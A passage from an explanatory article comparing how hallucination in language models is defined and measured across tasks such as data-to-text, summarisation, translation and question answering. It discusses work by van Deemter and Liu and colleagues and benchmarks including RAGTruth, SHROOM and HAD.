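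Fan and colleagues also included coding questions. Code rarely comes with citations, so they counted a whole response as failed if it used something that didn't exist, such as an invented function. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed in the first three subjects and the percentage of responses that failed in coding. Both models in the table now have successors.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | GPT-5.2 thinking, from memory | GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search |
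|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Searching halved Claude's average, but it didn't help everywhere. Claude did slightly worse on coding with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law.

Search was better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones accurately. On questions about research, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cited the original SimpleQA paper but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

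As with the news assistants, a claim with a bad citation may still be true, so a failure rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false.

The test also does little to measure whether an answer is informative enough. Fan and colleagues checked at most five randomly chosen claims from each response, so that a model couldn't improve its score simply by writing less. But a response with five trivial, well-sourced claims would still get a perfect score, even if it didn't answer the user's question.

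Errors can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The model receives the whole conversation each time, including its own mistakes, and may treat those mistakes as fact.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. Models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented and more likely to give a wrong answer when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains a little information about obscure items, enough to make a model more likely to guess. If they are right, tests that use only invented items will make models look better at declining than they are.

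### What an answer leaves unsaid

An answer can pass all of these checks and still mislead, like the forecast that left out a hurricane and the boast about a permanent job at a nearly bankrupt company. Van Deemter analyses both examples using a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions, which can describe what a hearer will conclude from what a speaker says. He takes two concepts from *A Logical Account of Lying*, by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010).

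The forecast is a case of "withholding information". Let q be "there will be a hurricane". Three things are true:

- There will be a hurricane (q).
- The speaker doesn't tell the hearer so (¬Cq, where C means "the speaker communicates").
- The hearer believes that the speaker would mention a hurricane if one were coming (B(q → Cq), where B means "the hearer believes").

The boast is a "half truth". Let p be "I have a permanent job", and let r be a false conclusion such as "my income is secure". The conditions are now:

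- The speaker communicates p, which is true (Cp and p).
- The speaker doesn't communicate r, which is false (¬Cr and ¬r).
- The hearer believes that r follows from p (B(p → r)).

Silence misleads the hearer in the first case, and a true statement does in the second, as in the basketball report that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team.

Van Deemter's formulas don't refer to intention, even though the words "withholding" and "half truth" suggest a speaker who wants to mislead. This makes the formulas easier to apply to a language model, because an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the model has intentions, and the reader ends up with the same false belief either way.

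The formulas don't require the speaker to know the truth either. A forecaster who had no way of predicting the hurricane would count as withholding information about it, which is not what most people mean by the word. For a model, it matters whether it lacked the information or left it out, because the remedies are different. One could require the speaker to believe q, and test this by asking the model directly whether a hurricane is coming. If the answer is yes, the model had the information, at least when asked. It might still have left the hurricane out because it failed to identify it as relevant, so an accusation of deception would need further evidence.

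Van Deemter suggests having annotators try these categories on essays, and he expects them to disagree substantially. Every answer leaves out countless truths, and an omission is withholding only if the reader would have expected it to be included. Annotators therefore have to judge what a reader expects as well as what is true. Results from data-to-text are discouraging, since the three specialists in the study by Song and colleagues agreed no better than chance on which statements were misleading.

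The rewriting experiment doesn't settle the matter. Repairing the forecast would mean adding the hurricane without deleting anything. Liu and colleagues looked for hallucinations that participants had corrected only by adding text and found no clear case. But participants were asked to correct false information and discouraged from making major changes, so they had little reason to look for omissions.

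Annotation might work better if one annotator wrote down what a particular reader, such as someone planning a beach holiday, would conclude from the answer, and another checked whether those conclusions are true. The annotators might still disagree, but it would be clear whether they disagreed about what the reader would conclude or about the facts.

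## One definition or several: the cases compared

The nine cases run from a restaurant description to an answer from memory. The table shows what evaluators usually expect in each case and where they disagree.

| Case | Compared with | Must include | True additions | Errors in the source | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant description | the listed facts | every fact | not allowed | keep | an invented or missing detail |
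| Sentences from triples | the triples | every triple | not allowed | keep, however absurd | a silent correction |
| Highlighted cells | the whole table and its titles | the highlighted cells | only if the table entails them | keep | a wrong total or comparison |
| Translation | the original and its context | everything | only if the context supports them | keep | a small change that readers can't see |
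| Basketball report | the game data or the real world | the main events | allowed if the real world is the standard | keep only if the data are the standard | a true sentence that misleads |
| News summary | the article | the main points | disputed | keep | an unsupported detail |
| Medical note | the consultation | whatever could affect care | not allowed | keep, as the patient's account | a missing critical fact |
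| Answer from a document | the document | what the question asks for | not if the prompt forbids them | usually keep, ideally with a warning | a claim that the document doesn't support |
| Answer from memory | the real world | what the question asks for | allowed | no source | a confident guess |

The further down the table a task is, the less of the input its output has to include. The rules on adding information don't follow the same order, so the tasks don't form a single scale from strict to lenient. For example, a sports report may be allowed a true detail that isn't in the data, but a medical note should contain only what came up in the consultation.

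### One output under five tasks

Suppose the source is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, is 330 metres tall and has three levels for visitors." The year is wrong, because the tower opened in 1889. A model writes "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1899 and is 330 metres tall." It has repeated the wrong year, added the city and left out the three levels.

The table gives the verdict on each of these under five tasks. The verdicts for the translation assume that the source is in French. For the two answers, the question is when the tower opened and how tall it is.

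| Task | "1899" | "in Paris" | No mention of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express a list of facts | correct | error | error |
| Translate | correct | error, unless the context supports it | error |
| Summarise | correct | disputed | acceptable |
| Answer from the source | correct | error if the prompt forbids outside facts | acceptable |
| Answer from memory | error | correct | acceptable |

The output has two errors if the task is to describe listed facts. It has one error if the task is to answer from memory, and that error is the year, which is correct under the other four tasks. Van Deemter would class the source and the output as logically independent each time, but the task determines which of their differences are errors.

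### The case for a single definition

Liu and colleagues argue that one definition of hallucination can nevertheless cover every task, as long as the evaluator specifies three things:

- The reference world (W) determines what counts as true. Formally, it consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of instructions and events, and rules about which combinations can occur. In practice it can be an article, a database, a web page or the real world.
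- The view (V) is the part of that world that the model can see.
- The conflict policy (P) settles disagreements between sources, as in the Freedonia example.

The evaluator then splits the output y into a set of claims, C(y). For an input x, each claim c is true, false or unknown, which the evaluator records as T(x, c). The output hallucinates if and only if

T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

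This handles the year in the Eiffel Tower example well, because "1899" is true if the reference world is the source and false if it is the real world. It also resolves the dispute over Sherlock Holmes's address, because the two researchers have chosen different reference worlds.

The definition also extends to tasks beyond the nine. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model has to click the "Submit" button on a payment page and reports that it is doing so, but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. Here the page is the reference world, and the claim that a "Submit" button exists is false.

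The definition works best in a world that someone can specify completely, such as a chess position. A program can work out whether White can capture the queen in one move, so nobody has to label the answers by hand. Researchers can also vary the model's input without changing the correct answer, for example by giving it the current board with or without the earlier moves.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination doesn't depend on the view, meaning the part of the reference world the model could see, and this matters for fairness. The model that misreported the Minnesota referendum had not seen which percentage was the "yes" vote. If the full table is the reference world, the model hallucinated even though it had no way of knowing the result. Anyone repairing the system therefore needs to know what the model could see as well as whether it hallucinated.

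### Omissions and unsupported claims

The definition doesn't cover omissions, because a missing fact isn't a claim and so can't be false. A restaurant description isn't counted as wrong for leaving out the price, and an empty page contains no errors at all. Liu and colleagues accept a similar result. In their example, a model that lacks information about the "Submit" button on a page and responds that it is unsure how to continue doesn't hallucinate, but it still fails at its task. They reserve "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, and treat bad plans and ignored instructions as other kinds of error.

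That is a reasonable use of the word, but it covers only whether everything in a text is true, and veracity also depends on whether the text leaves out part of the truth.

Some omissions might still count as hallucinations because they imply false claims. Liu and colleagues write in one place that a model hallucinates when its outputs "imply" false claims, and in another that C(y) contains the claims the output expresses. If implied claims count, a forecast that doesn't mention an approaching hurricane contains the false claim that none is coming. But Liu and colleagues let each evaluator decide how to extract claims. Many omissions also imply nothing false. For example, few readers would conclude from a missing price that a restaurant is expensive.

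Unsupported claims cause a different difficulty. Liu and colleagues use the news item about TechCorp, whose chief executive blamed supply chain disruptions for a revenue shortfall. In a model's summary, TechCorp exceeded analysts' expectations and the chief executive praised its strong performance. The article contradicts the first claim, because revenue was below expectations. The second claim is unsupported rather than contradicted, because the article doesn't mention praise and a chief executive can blame disruptions for a shortfall and still praise the company.

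Liu and colleagues nevertheless count the praise as false because they stipulate that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events", so anything it doesn't report did not happen. Without that rule, the claim would be unknown, like the population of Freedonia, and an unknown claim doesn't make an output a hallucination. The same applies to "in Paris". The definition therefore includes what earlier research calls extrinsic hallucinations only if the evaluator treats the source as complete.

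Treating a source as complete can be dangerous. Suppose nobody mentions allergies during a medical consultation. If we treat the transcript as complete, "the patient has no allergies" counts as true, and a note that says so would pass. Perplexity made the same mistake when it treated a broadcaster's silence about Elon Musk's alleged salute as a denial.

A safer approach is to keep "unknown" as a separate verdict and decide for each task whether it counts as an error, as it does in FACTS Grounding. This rule would fit Liu and colleagues' scheme, but it would change their definition, which depends only on false claims.

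Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the real world is never fully specified, and they recommend using a limited, dated reference instead, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day. Other researchers can then reproduce the verdicts, but the verdicts measure agreement with that copy rather than truth. A true statement that the copy did not cover would be judged unknown.

### Whether tasks need separate treatment

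Liu and colleagues consider the objection that a shared definition has no practical use, because engineers already have separate methods for reducing errors in summaries, answers and the actions of software agents. They reply that a common structure helps to predict which methods will work where. Document search greatly reduces errors in factual answers, because the relevant world consists of documents and search gives the model more of them. It hardly helps a model that has to predict what a program will do, because the world there is the state of the program. The structure also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries but less accurate about facts, since the two tests use different worlds.

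This answers the engineers but not van Deemter, who objects that the uses of language models differ so much that veracity "cannot mean the same thing in all these cases". His two entailment questions apply fully to some tasks, only partly to others, and not at all to essays.

The two positions are more similar than they seem. Liu and colleagues let the world and the conflict policy vary with the task, so they offer a shared template, but the standard depends on the task. Van Deemter uses the same two questions wherever he can. The main difference is that his analysis includes omissions.

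A template for all nine cases would need two more settings, one for the content the output must include and one for whether an unknown claim is an error. It could then describe every row of the first table. But no template can determine which facts in a consultation are critical or how much information an essay should give, so whoever fills it in would still have to make these hard decisions.

### RAGTruth: four labels for three tasks

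Several groups have applied one set of labels to different tasks, which shows how a shared standard works in practice. For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues had six models answer everyday questions using three passages each, describe restaurants and bars from data and customer reviews, and summarise news articles. Annotators checked all 17,790 responses and marked the errors. The models date from 2023, but researchers still use the collection to test error detectors, for example in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

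The four labels distinguish whether the marked passage conflicts with the source or adds baseless information, and whether it does so evidently or subtly.

| Label | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | the restaurant doesn't take reservations | it takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | the restaurant is always crowded | it is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | the restaurant offers takeaway | it offers takeaway and delivery |
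| Subtle baseless information | "Amazing happy hour" | the happy hour is from 4 to 7 pm every day |

The line between evident and subtle is not always clear. The definition of subtle baseless information refers to inferred details and opinions, but nobody could infer happy hour times from a customer's praise.

Data-to-text had by far the most errors. The last column gives the share of marked passages that annotators thought might be true even though the source didn't support them.

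| Task | Responses with a hallucination | Marked passages that may be true |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from passages | 29.1% | 29% |
| Business descriptions | 68.6% | 10% |
| News summaries | 29.8% | 8% |

Answers and summaries have nearly the same rate, but an evaluator who accepts true additions would reject far fewer of the marked passages in the answers. The annotators applied the same rule on additions to all three tasks, although the models had received different instructions. The prompts for answers and business descriptions told the model to use only the material supplied. The prompt for summaries asked only for a summary of a certain length, so a model that added a politician's first name broke no instruction.

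Part of the high rate for business descriptions comes from empty fields. When the field for outdoor seating was empty, for example, models often wrote that the restaurant had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as baseless information because an empty field means the value is unknown. These statements account for 17.7% of the marked passages in the business descriptions. If the data were treated as complete, some of them would be correct, so Liu and colleagues' choice between "unknown" and "false" has a measurable effect here.

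That choice also affects the comparison between models. Hallucinations appeared in 290 of GPT-4's 1,033 business descriptions and 272 of GPT-3.5's, which makes GPT-4 look slightly worse. But 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked passages involved an empty field, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. Without those passages, GPT-4 would have 145 marked passages and GPT-3.5 would have 315.

Even without the empty fields, the business descriptions had far more marked passages than the other tasks. They were about a third longer than the answers on average, too small a difference to explain the gap. Niu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to models mishandling the format of the data, especially times and attributes. The causes of error may also differ between tasks. Longer articles led to more errors in the summaries, but longer inputs made hardly any difference in the other two tasks.

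None of the four labels covers omissions. The prompt for business descriptions told the models to cover the customer reviews, but ignoring them would not count as an error. The prompt for answers gave the models a sentence to use when the passages didn't contain the answer. A model that always used it would apparently have a hallucination rate of zero, because there is no label for wrongly declining.

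Detectors' scores are also hard to compare across tasks. When asked which responses contained a hallucination, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 score of 78.3 for business descriptions, 47.6 for summaries and 45.6 for answers to questions. A program that flagged every response would score about 81, 46 and 45, assuming that errors were as common in the test responses as in the whole collection. The differences in GPT-4 Turbo's scores therefore mostly reflect how common errors were in each task.

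### SHROOM: a different reference for each task

Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, describe SHROOM, a competition that applied the same question to every output but varied the reference text. Five annotators judged whether each of 4,000 outputs contained only information that the reference supported. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024), by one of the competing teams, explains that each item in the data records which text is the reference.

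- For definitions of words, the reference is the intended definition. The model's input is an example of the word in use, and an example doesn't entail a definition.
- For translations and paraphrases, it can be either the input or the intended output, because both should mean the same.
- For summaries, it would have to be the input. The organisers left summaries out because they considered the annotation too unreliable.

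This is a sensible compromise between one standard and several, because the annotators always apply the same test and the organisers decide what to apply it to.

Annotators judged definitions to be hallucinations most often, followed by translations and then paraphrases. Mickus and colleagues suggest that harder tasks lead to more hallucinations, since a model defining a word has to rely on what it learned in training, while the input to a translation already contains the meaning. They may be right, but their sample can't show it, because they chose the outputs differently for each task. They made the model write longer sentences for some of the paraphrases to provoke hallucinations, and used languages with little training data for some of the translations.

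The yes-or-no question tests entailment in only one direction, from the reference to the output. If the reference definition of "poodle" is "a breed of dog with curly hair", the output "an animal" passes. A "no" also doesn't show whether the output contradicts the reference or just adds to it.

The best systems in the competition got 15–19% of the items wrong. Mickus and colleagues point out that one would expect this error rate from a system that handled the clear items well and guessed on the roughly 30% where annotators were split. No system could do much better without predicting which answer most annotators would choose on those split items.

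### HAD: eleven categories that depend on the task

*HAD* comes closest to building the task into the labels. It has categories for omission and for baseless information, but they apply only if the task forbids those things. The other nine cover ignored instructions, contradictions of the input, contradictions and muddle within the output, and four kinds of error about the real world. It divides tasks into four groups:

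| Group | Examples | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | paraphrase, data-to-text | reflect the input without adding, omitting or changing anything |
| Condensation | summaries, answers from a text | keep the key details |
| Expansion | stories, long answers | add detail and stay coherent; long answers must also be factually accurate |
| Continuation | short answers, mathematics, dialogue | continue without contradictions; the need for accuracy depends on the subject |

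In one example, the task is to correct the spelling in "The dog barked loudley at it's foe." An output that leaves out the foe contains an omission, and one that turns the foe into a squirrel on a branch contains baseless information, though the same detail would be acceptable if the task were to write a story.

The researchers count omissions as a type of hallucination, but Liu and colleagues' definition excludes them. Two papers could therefore report hallucination rates for the same restaurant descriptions but differ on whether a missing price counts as a hallucination.

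The data can't show which errors are common in which tasks. The researchers had GPT-4o insert one error into each of tens of thousands of correct outputs, and they chose how many errors of each type to include. They then trained models to detect and classify the errors. The main one, with 14 billion parameters, had these F1 scores on a separate test set:

| Error | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Baseless information | 84.8 |
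| Contradiction of the input | 71.4 |
| Omission | 70.7 |
| One wrong fact about the world | 35.9 |
| Several real-world facts wrongly combined | 26.9 |

A detector can find the first three kinds by comparing two texts, but it needs knowledge for the other two. When the researchers added a related paragraph from Wikipedia, the score for wrongly combined facts rose to 52.2, although the score for a single wrong fact only reached 37.8. (There were just 54 and 66 examples of these errors.)

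Artificial errors also seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. The same model distinguished correct from faulty outputs 89% of the time on its own test set. On FaithBench, whose summaries contain mistakes that models made naturally, its balanced accuracy was 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

The trained models give each output only one label, which is a problem for the sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The table shows how five schemes would treat this sentence if the task were to paraphrase the source, which requires expressing everything the source says.

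| Scheme | "in Paris" | No mention of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | baseless information, possibly true | no label |
| Mickus and colleagues | hallucination, if most annotators object to it | no effect |
| *HAD* | baseless information, if the detector picks this error | omission, if the detector picks this error |
| Liu and colleagues | unknown, or false if the source is complete | no effect |
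| Van Deemter | too strong on its own; independent together with the omission | too weak on its own; independent together with the addition |

### How well people and models agree

Even with a fixed set of labels, the results depend on who applies them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six language models mark errors in 1,200 data-to-text outputs about weather, phones and football matches, and in 2,854 translations from English. They compared the models' marks on the data-to-text outputs with those of crowdworkers who had passed a test, and the marks on the translations with existing ones by professional translators.

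The agreement scores in the table are F1 scores, which give partial credit when two marked passages overlap, but only if both annotators chose the same label.

| Annotator | Data-to-text: texts with an error | Translation: texts with an error | Data-to-text: agreement with people | Translation: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 34% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 69% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
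| o3-mini | 64% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 56% | 64% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 93% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 94% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

People found errors in twice as many data-to-text outputs as translations. GPT-4o marked errors about equally often in the two tasks, and DeepSeek marked them more often in translations. If someone had relied on a single model, their conclusion about which task had more errors would therefore have depended on the model they chose.

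Agreement was low in both tasks. When agreement didn't require the same label, the best scores rose to 0.46 for data-to-text and 0.37 for translation. The models seem to do better on data-to-text, but the two tasks are hard to compare because data-to-text had six labels, such as "contradictory" and "misleading", while translation had only "major" and "minor". All of these models now have successors, which may agree with people more closely.

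Low agreement with people doesn't necessarily mean the models were wrong. On data-to-text, the strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. Kasner and colleagues also checked samples of the data-to-text marks, and judged 52 of the models' 108 marks and 49 of the people's 108 fully correct. The models' sample had the same number of marks from each category, so it doesn't show what share of all their marks were correct. Kasner and colleagues didn't check the translations this way because they didn't know most of the languages well enough.

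They also note that marking passages in the output is a poor way to record omissions.

### Comparing hallucination rates across tasks

Counting marks per text rather than per 100 words can reverse a comparison between tasks, even when the annotators stay the same. People made about 2.5 marks per text in Kasner and colleagues' data-to-text outputs and 0.7 per translation. But the data-to-text outputs averaged 118 words and the translations only 26, so the rates per 100 words were about 2.1 for data-to-text and 2.8 for translation. Not all the marks concern truthfulness, because the translators also marked grammar and style, and the crowdworkers marked repetition.

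Error rates can vary as much within a task as between tasks. The translators found errors in 82% of the translations into Icelandic but in only 12% of those into Japanese. The models, on average, found errors in 86% of the Icelandic translations and 71% of the Japanese ones. The translators may have been stricter in one language than in the other, which could explain part of the gap between their two rates.

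Different hallucination rates on two tasks therefore don't show that a model is more truthful in one than in the other. Models may also rank differently from one task to another. In Niu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 hallucinated in the fewest answers, but GPT-3.5 hallucinated in the fewest summaries. Llama 2 7B did worst on answers and Mistral 7B on summaries.

Comparisons within a task are much safer when the inputs, prompt, standard and annotator stay the same. If a new training method then reduces hallucinations in summaries by 40%, the improvement is probably real, as long as the summaries haven't also become less informative. But a result like this gives little reason to expect the same improvement when the model answers from memory, because it then has no article to follow.

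Anyone who has to compare tasks can at least publish separate counts of contradictions, unsupported claims and omissions, along with the length of the texts. Niu and colleagues set a good example by also marking additions that may be true and empty fields. With these marks, a hospital can count every unsupported statement as an error and a travel website can accept the true ones, without either having to annotate the texts again.
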